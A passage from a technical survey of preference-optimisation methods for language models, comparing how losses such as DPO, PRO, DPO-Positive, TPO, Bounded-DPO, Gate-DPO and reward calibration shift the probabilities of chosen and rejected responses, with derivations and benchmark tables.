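| D2O | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| D2O without the model's samples | −0.91 | 34.3% |
| D2O without special instructions for sampling | 1.09 | 21.8% |

Most of the improvement over DPO on human pairs comes from the data, since ordinary DPO with the same negatives and samples already reaches −2.97. Averaging accounts for the rest. Without the model's samples, the loss reduces to NPO's formula and does much worse.

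D2O gives the model extra instructions, including moral ones, when sampling its anchors. Without them, the method barely reduces harmfulness. Although the human labels in D2O are all negative, the instructed model supplies positive examples, and the policy learns to behave without instructions as it already could with them. A helpfulness score also fell from −11.86 to −13.17, so D2O gave up some usefulness for safety.

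### Proximalized Preference Optimization

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, took DPO apart and found the same kind of terms inside it. Let $\Delta$ be the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid, which is $\beta$ times the margin relative to the reference model. For a single pair, the DPO loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)=-\frac{\Delta}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)-\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

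The first part pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down with constant strength. The second part is the same whichever response the annotator preferred, and it pulls the margin $\Delta$ back towards zero. As the margin grows, this pull nearly cancels the push, so DPO's weight shrinks.

DPO has a built-in regulariser that keeps the policy near the reference model, but on stored data it measures only the gap between the two responses in a pair, so it doesn't penalise the policy for making both less likely by the same factor. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. Abdolmaleki and colleagues noticed a similar difference between PMPO and IPO, the pairwise loss with a fixed target margin. Both methods push good responses up and bad responses down in the same way, up to a constant factor, but IPO's regulariser penalises the variance of the log-ratio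 between the policy and the reference model, while PMPO's penalises its mean. Shifting every log-ratio by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged, so IPO's regulariser doesn't penalise it.

The remedy is to apply the regulariser to all possible responses, not just the stored pairs, which is possible because it needs no preference labels. Guo and colleagues prove that at any optimum of this full version, the probability of every unlabelled response has changed by the same factor $C$ relative to the reference model. The factor is larger than $C$ for responses with positive feedback and smaller than $C$ for those with negative feedback. With a single pair, the chosen response can't end less likely than it began, because every other response would then be less likely too and the probabilities would no longer sum to one.

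Comparing all responses is impossible, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) lumps the unlabelled ones together into one "hyper response". Its probability is whatever the labelled responses leave over. For long texts that is practically 1 both before and after training, so the implementation sets the hyper response's log-ratio to zero. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the pairwise loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

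$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+h(r_w)+h(r_l),\qquad h(r)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r)$$

This is DPO plus a term for each stored response that pulls its probability back towards its starting value. In the two training runs compared earlier, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities changed by +2 and −2 in the first and by −3 and −7 in the second. With $\beta=0.1$, both runs have a DPO loss of 0.51. Their PRO losses are 1.91 and 1.97, so the first run now has the lower loss.

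The simplified loss keeps the probabilities of the stored responses from moving far, but it no longer distinguishes among the unlabelled ones. Guo and colleagues argue that nearly all unlabelled responses start with tiny probabilities, so modest increases won't make them common. That is less reassuring for the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, because the models already complied with a fifth to a quarter of unsafe requests before training.

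In Guo and colleagues' experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO's responses kept getting longer and its win rate fell, while PRO kept both steady. KTO was in between, with its average response growing from 114 to 236 tokens during training and its win rate falling by 6.6 points. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because KTO's push on a response fades when the response has become either much more or much less likely. If training on other data makes a good response much less likely before KTO trains on it, the push that should restore it has vanished. Ethayarajh and colleagues had tested a loss that fades in only one direction, and it scored 11 points lower than KTO on GSM8K. The two results come from different models and data, and which loss works better may depend on how noisy the labels are.

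On a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, with the best $\beta$ for each method, the results were closer.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | IFEval (following precise instructions) | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| PRO, paired data | 20.2 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| PRO, single labels | 20.5 | 30.1 | 59.8 |

The lead on AlpacaEval is too small to mean much, but the lead on IFEval is substantial. PRO did about as well with single labels as with pairs, so pairing the responses added little information here. Rankings like these may not hold at other model sizes. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) implemented 51 training algorithms in one framework, with only the loss differing between runs of different offline methods, and found that their ranking changed with model size.

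### When unpaired negatives are the only data

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most practical feedback is a thumbs up or down on one response. Running generated code also gives a pass or fail for each response, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to learn from these results. However, most of these sources of feedback supply both good and bad examples, though not necessarily for the same prompt.

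Data with almost no good responses are much harder to use. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses from a dialogue dataset and trained Pythia on the rest. With the settings that had worked on balanced data, the win rate was 22.6% for KTO and 5.6% for PRO, and both models repeated meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold didn't help. Strengthening PRO's regulariser sevenfold raised its win rate to 57.2%, slightly above its 53.4% on the full data. Discarding 99% of the bad responses instead didn't cause this problem, and both methods had win rates of about 48% without retuning.

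The recovery to 57.2% is impressive, although it is the best of four settings. But the model had already been fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses before the negative training began. Each method that used negatives successfully had some other source of information about what a good response looks like. In D2O this was the instructed samples, and in PMPO it was the reference model.

This follows from the derivation of PMPO. Its target is the reference model with the bad responses removed, so it can only redistribute probability among responses the reference model already produces. Removing bad responses one at a time would have almost no effect, because any single long response has almost no probability to begin with. The model has to generalise from a few bad examples to similar ones, and the KL term has to stop it from generalising too far.

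Developers who have only bad responses can often sample new responses until they find a good one, provided a program or a reward model can judge them. Even a model that seldom solves a problem will often produce a correct solution within a few dozen attempts, and that solution can be paired with any of the failures. Developers are left with only bad responses when the model almost never succeeds, or when the data consist of incidents and complaints and nobody is available to judge replacements. PMPO and PRO can use such data, but DPO can't, because it has no loss for an unpaired response. Where pairs exist, PMPO's language experiment shows no clear advantage over DPO, and the gains from KTO and PRO come mainly from limiting how strongly each response pushes the model.

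## Alternative fixes: raising the chosen response or limiting the push on the rejected one

The methods so far push the model harder away from bad text or apply that push to different targets. Many other researchers think DPO already pushes the rejected response down too hard. Some of them add a term that raises the probability of a good response, and others weaken the push on the rejected one.

### How hard is too hard?

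Chen and colleagues turned "too hard" into a condition that a trainer can check during training. Write $\rho$ for the cosine between the gradients $s_w$ and $s_l$ of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and suppose it is positive, as it usually is. The chosen response then holds steady or rises, while the rejected one holds steady or falls, exactly when

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

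This range is called the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability when the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is below the band and gain probability when it is above. In the earlier example with gradient lengths of 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below this band, so the chosen response loses probability.

For a single pair, doubling the push on the chosen response has the same effect as halving the push on the rejected one, apart from the size of the step, because only the ratio of the two pushes matters. The fixes differ mainly in how this ratio changes during training.

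The band also narrows as the two responses become more alike. At a cosine of 0.95, its upper limit is only 11% above its lower limit, so a fixed ratio is unlikely to suit a whole dataset.

### Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response

The oldest remedy is to keep imitating the chosen response during preference training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

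The push on the rejected response stays at $d_l=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$, where $\tilde m$ is the margin relative to the reference model. The push on the chosen one becomes $d_w=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)+\alpha$. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that DPO's part of $d_w$ fades as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's part, $\alpha$, stays constant. DPO's part also never exceeds $\beta$, so with the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the likelihood term is always at least ten times as strong. It is 20 times as strong at the start of training and about 1,500 times as strong once the margin reaches 50. By then, training does little except make the model imitate the chosen responses, and this slows only when the model can nearly reproduce them.

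The ratio starts at 21, far above the band's upper limit of 1.875 in the example, so the rejected response should become more likely along with the chosen one. Chen and colleagues often saw this happen under CPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and includes a likelihood term.

The factor of ten applies only if both terms use the summed log-probability of the response. If a trainer instead averages the likelihood term over the tokens of a 200-token response, a weight of 1 is equivalent to a weight of 0.005 on the summed log-probability. This is a tenth of DPO's initial push, and it exceeds DPO's push only once the margin reaches about 29. Two papers that both report $\alpha=1$ may therefore describe very different training runs.

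Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for one pair of responses with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss looked much like DPO's, and with $\alpha=10$ it pulled the policy far from the reference model. Only $\alpha=1$ gave the behaviour they wanted. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a deliberately extreme run. Under plain DPO, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. With the likelihood term, the chosen responses approached a probability of 1 and the rejected ones approached 0, but the model ended far from the reference in KL divergence.

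### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive, from 2024, raises the chosen response only when it has lost ground. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the two responses to the reference model. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big)$$

If the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, the last term is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. If it is below, the expression in the brackets becomes $(1+\lambda)r_w-r_l$, so the ratio $d_w/d_l$ jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$. Because the extra push is inside the sigmoid, it fades with the rest of the loss and doesn't come to dominate as a constant push would.

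Cho and colleagues argue that DPO-Positive keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely but does little to make it more likely. The loss can still approach zero if the rejected response's probability does, whatever the chosen response's probability is. They trained a small network on four prompts with four possible responses each. On one prompt, DPO-Positive left the chosen response's probability almost unchanged, and on some prompts it failed to suppress responses outside the pair. In the long Qwen run, though, it worked as intended. The chosen responses became more likely, the rejected ones became less likely, and the model stayed close to the reference model.

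### A separate gold response

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, apply the likelihood term to a third response, $y_{\mathrm{gold}}$, which should be better than both members of the pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{gold}}\mid x)$$

Here $m$ is the pair's plain margin. The method, called TPO, adds a third response for the model to imitate, whereas DPO with Penalization adds one to avoid. TPO has no reference model. It also needs no separate fine-tuning stage, because the gold term fine-tunes the model while the pair trains the preference.

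If the gold response is the same text as the chosen one, the loss becomes CPO's. Saeidi and colleagues report that the chosen response lost probability under CPO despite the term meant to raise it, which they call an optimisation conflict. Chen and colleagues found that it gained probability under the same loss, so the outcome presumably depends on the weight of the likelihood term and on the data. With a separate gold response, the likelihood and preference terms no longer act directly on the same text, but the gold response can still lose probability because of its similarity to the rejected one.

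The experiments used Llama 3 base models and UltraFeedback prompts, with three of the four scored responses to each prompt. The DPO baselines were trained first to imitate the gold responses and then on the pairs. All runs below used 10,000 prompts for preference training. MixEval-Hard is a set of difficult queries with known answers. Arena-Hard has 500 demanding prompts, and a judge compares the model's responses with those of an early GPT-4.

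| Method | Gold responses used | GSM8K | MixEval-Hard | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10,000 | 36.7 | 25.9 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 20,000 | 49.8 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| DPO | 40,000 | 46.8 | 25.2 | 7.8 |
| TPO | 10,000 | 52.2 | 31.2 | 6.7 |

TPO's lead of 15.5 points on GSM8K shrinks to 2.4 when DPO starts from a better fine-tuned model, and on Arena-Hard TPO falls slightly behind. TPO's GSM8K score also hardly changes with the amount of data, at 51.9% with 5,000 prompts and 51.2% with 40,000. If the model were learning to solve problems from TPO, more data should have helped. It seems more likely that the base model could already solve them and that the separate fine-tuning stage damaged that ability in the baselines.

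With an instruction-tuned Llama 3, Saeidi and colleagues report 77.2% on GSM8K for TPO and 54.5% for DPO, but they copied the DPO figure from Meng and colleagues' paper. In *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what seems to be the same starting model with different prompting, and measured 78.5% before preference training and 70.5% after DPO. So TPO may have preserved the model's arithmetic rather than improved it. On Arena-Hard, TPO led DPO by only 1.1 points.

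The gold response apparently doesn't have to be better than the chosen one. When Saeidi and colleagues picked gold and chosen responses with equal scores, GSM8K fell from 52.2% to 51.5% and Arena-Hard rose from 6.7% to 8.2%. They conclude that using two different texts helps. But the comparison with CPO doesn't establish this, because their CPO runs also went through the separate fine-tuning stage. A TPO run from the same base model, with the chosen response also used as the gold one, would isolate the effect.

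TPO's gold term protects against bad labels. Saeidi and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair and left the gold responses unchanged. DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard dropped to zero, while TPO declined but still worked.

### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues' own method changes how the loss measures the rejected response. Bounded-DPO replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

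$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Even if the policy gives the rejected response zero probability, the mixture still gives it at least $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. Suppressing that response can therefore lower the loss only by a limited amount, and any further reduction requires raising the probability of the chosen one.

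A guarantee follows. Suppose that training starts from the reference model and the loss on a pair never rises. Then $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l)$ never drops below its starting value, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$. Since the mixture has a floor, so does the chosen response:

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, or 0.69 log units. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment with DPO, it lost 11.9 log units. But the proof covers only a single pair. Real training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, and the loss on any one of them can still rise.

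The table compares the losses on the pair from the earlier example, which has reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. It uses $\beta=1$, with $\alpha=1$ for the likelihood term, $\lambda=1$ for DPO-Positive and $\lambda=0.5$ for Bounded-DPO.

| Chosen, rejected | DPO | DPO plus likelihood | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1 (reference) | 0.693 | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
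| 0.6, 0.05 | 0.288 | 0.799 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| 0.2, 0.01 | 0.182 | 1.792 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| 0.2, 0.0001 | 0.002 | 1.611 | 0.004 | 0.694 |

DPO gives its lowest loss to the last policy, which halves the chosen response's probability and nearly eliminates the rejected one. DPO-Positive puts the two middle policies in the right order but still gives the last policy the lowest loss. Under the likelihood term and Bounded-DPO, the second policy has the lowest loss, and the last two have a higher loss than no training.

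The mixture also weakens the push on the rejected response from the very first step. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=1+\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ the ratio starts at 2. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5, the ratio is about 149 and the push on that response has practically stopped. For a 200-token response, each token's probability has then fallen by only 2.5% on average. From then on, Bounded-DPO mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen response, as a likelihood term would, but with a weight that starts near $\beta/2$ and fades as that response becomes more likely. Its optimum for a single pair, which Cho and colleagues also derive, gives the chosen response a probability of 1, as pure imitation would.

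They trained Qwen 2.5 models and tested them on IFEval and GSM8K.

| | IFEval, 0.5 billion | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus likelihood | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO comes first in every column, but the margins are small and each figure comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 items, so a score near 73% has a standard error of almost two points. Bounded-DPO also beat DPO at every value of $\lambda$ tested on the small model, which is more persuasive.

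### Gate-DPO

Bounded-DPO weakens the push according to how far the rejected response has fallen. Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, looks at how likely the response is now, wherever it started. It takes the geometric mean $s$ of the rejected response's token probabilities and computes a gate:

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

The gate then multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss, and training treats the gate as a constant. At a mean token probability of 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and DPO is almost unchanged. At 0.1, the gate halves the push on the rejected response, and at 0.05 it reduces the push to 8% of its full strength.

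The gate also preserves more of the push on the chosen response when the rejected one becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed and the rejected one's has fallen by 50. DPO's weight on the chosen response is then only 0.0007, because the margin between the two is already large. With $g=0.1$, the loss counts only 5 of those 50 units, and the weight is 0.038, more than fifty times as large.

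Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows changes in log-probability since the start of preference training. The token-level version of the gate uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of their mean.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
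| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

The gate reverses the fall of the chosen responses and nearly eliminates the damage to unrelated text, but it produces a much smaller margin. That smaller margin probably accounts for part of the improvement over DPO, because separating the pairs less is likely to do less harm. IPO is a fairer comparison because it reached the same margin of 8.48, and its unrelated responses still fell by 7.82.

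Cal-DPO, which adds terms that pull each response's log-ratio towards a fixed target, also raised the probability of the chosen responses without a gate. So a loss doesn't have to detect improbable responses to avoid the problem. It may be enough to limit how far the loss pushes down the rejected response.

Mouiche and Bahi argue that the push against rejected responses should weaken only when those responses are improbable. They cite DPO-Shift as evidence, which multiplies the rejected log-ratio by the same factor for every pair and barely helped. But that result depends on the factor, since a factor near 1 would leave DPO almost unchanged. At its default settings, the token-level gate cannot fall below 0.44, yet it did as well for the chosen responses as a gate that can fall almost to zero. Running DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.44 would show whether the push must weaken specifically for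 improbable responses or whether roughly halving it for every pair is enough.

With the same default thresholds, the likelihood of the chosen responses rose for all four models tested, on two datasets. The results of DPO alone varied a lot, however. On LLaMA-7B, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell by only 0.06 log units on one dataset and rose by 1.13 on the other, so there was little for the gate to fix.

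The gate would probably do little for a capable model trained on its own samples either. Such responses often have a mean token probability of 0.6 or more, where the gate is fully open. For that mean to fall from 0.6 to 0.1, the log-probability of a 200-token response would have to drop by about 358, and DPO's rejected responses dropped by 26 in this experiment. Even on small models, the gate's effect is sensitive to the threshold. In one run on Pythia-410M with a threshold of 0.03, the gate hardly acted and the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 5.42.

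### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues aim for the middle of the band directly. The ratio that leaves the most room for error on both sides is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

so each response gets a weight inversely proportional to the length of its gradient. Their method, reward calibration, measures the two lengths during training and rescales the two pushes to reach this ratio. It leaves the value of the loss alone and works with most pairwise losses. Measuring gradients in full would be expensive, so they use only the model's output layer (or the last trainable layers, when most of the model is frozen) and smooth the ratio over many steps. On a 7-billion-parameter model this lengthened an 11-hour run by about 25 minutes.

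In the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 1.5, the calibrated weights are 1.22 for the chosen response and 0.82 for the rejected one. The chosen log-probability then rises at 0.24, where under DPO it fell at 0.2, and the rejected one falls at 0.37 instead of 1.05. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, the weights swap, and calibration pushes harder against the rejected response than DPO does. Calibration is therefore the only fix here that also handles pairs on which DPO pushes too weakly.

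The largest benchmark gain is hard to believe. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six tests from 24.26 to 36.44. The uncalibrated model scored 22.70% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is below chance. Yet it solved 37.60% of GSM8K problems, as many as the working models did. On three of the tests, its scores also match to two decimal places those of an uncalibrated model that Chen and colleagues trained with a different loss, DDRO. A model that failed at ARC this badly could hardly do arithmetic normally, so an error in scoring the answers seems more likely than a failure of DPO.

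The remaining changes on 7-billion-parameter models range from −0.05 to +1.33 points, except for a similarly suspicious recovery for DDRO. DPO on Qwen 2.5 gained 0.48 points.

The effect was larger on Pythia-2.8B, where DPO's ARC score rose from 34.0% to 37.1% and a judge preferred the calibrated DPO model 70.6% of the time on the AlpacaEval prompts. The same comparison gave 51.4% for BCE, a loss whose two weights depend on each response separately. BCE mostly stayed inside the band without calibration. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with a learning rate over a hundred times higher than for their other models, so DPO could do more damage there.

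### Floors, fading pushes and a changing $\beta$

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines a likelihood term on the chosen response, a margin loss that stops at a fixed target, and a third term that raises the probability of any token in the rejected response when it drops below roughly 0.3. On three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, SLIME beat DPO by 0.6 to 1.0 points on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions graded from 1 to 10, but DPO was ahead on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.2. Removing the likelihood term lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.94 points, and removing the third term lowered it by 0.41.

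Mao and colleagues' bidirectional negative feedback loss drops the comparison between responses and shrinks the push on each rejected token as that token's probability falls. For a token that starts at 0.8, the push on its logit is 0.2, falling to 0.1 when the probability reaches 0.4 and 0.02 at 0.08. Under gradient ascent, the push would grow from 0.2 to 0.92 over the same range. Mao and colleagues had in mind mathematics pairs, which often differ in a single token. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, the log-probability margin is only 2.8. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO then still applies 86% of its initial push if the reference model had no preference between the two digits.

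Pipano and colleagues derived SquaredPO by replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a different measure of distance. The resulting loss is DPO with each response's $\beta$ divided by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so a response that loses probability gets a larger $\beta$. Chosen responses lost less probability than under DPO. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, only 4.2% kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 99.6% under DPO.

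SquaredPO also stops rewarding increases in a chosen response's probability once it has risen by a factor of $e$, because $(\log t)/t$ peaks there. That is a tiny change for a long response, which may explain why the trained model's summaries beat the starting model's only 50.8% of the time after one pass and 51.0% after four. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass but fell to 34.7% after four.

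### Did healthier probabilities bring better responses?

Most of the striking probability measurements come from models with fewer than a billion parameters. There is some evidence that these models' responses improved too. Bounded-DPO gained 1.9 points over DPO on IFEval and 2.5 on GSM8K. Mouiche and Bahi used two language models to compare gated and ungated versions of four losses. The gated version won all 32 comparisons, including those on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. But every comparison used the same 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about nine points. Because the comparisons share prompts and models, they are also far from independent.

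With larger models and standard benchmarks, the gains over DPO are mostly small. Bounded-DPO beat DPO by 1.6 points on IFEval at 7 billion parameters. Pipano and colleagues measured both probabilities and benchmark scores on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After one pass, SquaredPO had clearly reduced the fall in the probability of chosen responses, but it scored 29.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval against DPO's 29.6%, and the two tied on MT-Bench.

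Mao and colleagues compared models trained with their loss against models released by Meng and colleagues. All the models were trained on the same preference data. The Arena-Hard figures are length-controlled.

| | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 |
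| CPO (likelihood term) | 44.6 | 79.2 | 28.1 | 42.3 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Bidirectional negative feedback | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 | 39.7 |

On Llama, DPO gave by far the best chat results but lost eight points on mathematics. CPO preserved the mathematics score but missed most of DPO's improvement in chat. Mao and colleagues' loss function achieved most of the chat improvement and lost little in mathematics. On Mistral, DPO hardly lowered the GSM8K score, and on Gemma 2 9B it raised the score slightly above that of the model before training. On Gemma, the new loss function tied with DPO on both tests.

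This pattern fits Razin and colleagues' view that likelihood displacement is often benign in open-ended chat. It also warns against treating the chosen response's probability as a measure of success. A model that imitates the chosen responses will score well on that measure, but Llama's chat results were much worse with CPO, the loss that does most to encourage imitation. (CPO also lacks a reference model, so the likelihood term may not deserve all the blame.)

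A developer has good reason to try one of these fixes if DPO has made their model worse at maths, or if they need to train for many passes over the same data. If DPO has already improved chat without losses elsewhere, the published gains are too small to expect much benefit from switching.

### Combining the fixes with a penalty on a third response

Most of these fixes change how DPO treats the stored pair, while DPO with Penalization adds a push against the reference model's greedy response $y_g$. In principle a trainer can use both. But the extra penalty changes the balance that the fixes are meant to protect. If $d_g$ is its weight and $s_g$ the gradient of the greedy response's log-probability, the chosen response now moves at

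$$\frac{dz_w}{dt}=d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\,(s_w\cdot s_l)-d_g\,(s_w\cdot s_g)$$

In the calibrated example, the chosen log-probability rose at 0.24. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.5 on a greedy response, whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the chosen response's gradient, makes that log-probability fall at 0.16. Reward calibration would not detect this because it uses only two of the three gradients. Bounded-DPO's guarantee also no longer holds, because the total loss can fall while the term that protects the chosen response rises.

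The likelihood term fits better because it would supply the retain loss that Sun's method lacks, whether applied to the chosen response or to a separate gold one. DPO-Positive could serve the same purpose with less imitation, because its extra push responds to a fall in the chosen response's probability, whatever the cause.

Gate-DPO's gate could limit the penalty itself. The greedy response starts with high token probabilities, so the gate would leave the penalty at full strength until training had made that response improbable, and then reduce it. SimNPO, the penalty in Sun's best runs, fades only mildly on its own. The gate would halve it once the mean token probability fell to 0.1 and nearly eliminate it soon after.

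The likelihood term conflicts with the penalty on the greedy response when that response is nearly the same text as the chosen one, which can easily happen if the model wrote its own preference data. One term would then raise the probability of text that the other lowers, and the outcome would depend mainly on their relative weights. Penalising a greedy response only if it scores below the chosen one would avoid the worst of this conflict.

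## How much the rejected response contributes to accuracy

Several of these fixes lose little by weakening the push away from the rejected response, which raises the question of how much that push contributes. The most direct test is to train a model to imitate only the chosen responses and compare it with one trained with DPO.

### Training on the chosen responses alone

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, ran this test on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They used the best as the chosen response and, for DPO, the worst as the rejected one.

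Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used much weaker chosen responses. In one experiment, they removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model roughly as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. In another, the chosen response was the greedy answer of the model being trained, and the rejected response came from a smaller model in the same family.

| Model and source of chosen responses | Test | Before | Imitation | DPO |
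|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, best of five | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| | IFEval | 74.3 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| | GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weaker models | Average of eight tests | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weaker models | Average of eight tests | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself | Average of eight tests | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

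When the chosen responses are strong, imitating them alone achieves 23.1 of the 23.8 points that DPO gains on AlpacaEval, about two thirds of its gain on TruthfulQA, and none of its gain on IFEval. When the chosen responses are weak, imitating them makes the model worse, so DPO's small improvements, of 0.4 to 1.2 points, depend entirely on comparing them with even worse responses.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones?

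Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that of the rejected ones matters little. When they used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one from second best to worst, the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 33.6% to 36.5%. When they used the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%.

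The second comparison also widens the gap between the two responses, so further datasets were built to separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap nearly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while holding the chosen responses constant added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, even though the gap more than tripled in one case.

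Geng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They generated all the chosen responses with Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as good as the starting model on average, and all the rejected ones with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed the larger model's response was better instead of having a judge compare each pair. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data, in which GPT-4o picked the best answers from much stronger models, gave 63.0.

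The 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the chosen responses scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the model trained on its answers scored 36.1, so imitation cannot explain this result.

A formula from Pan and colleagues shows how that can happen. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions from which the dataset's chosen and rejected responses are drawn. If the draws are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

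$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

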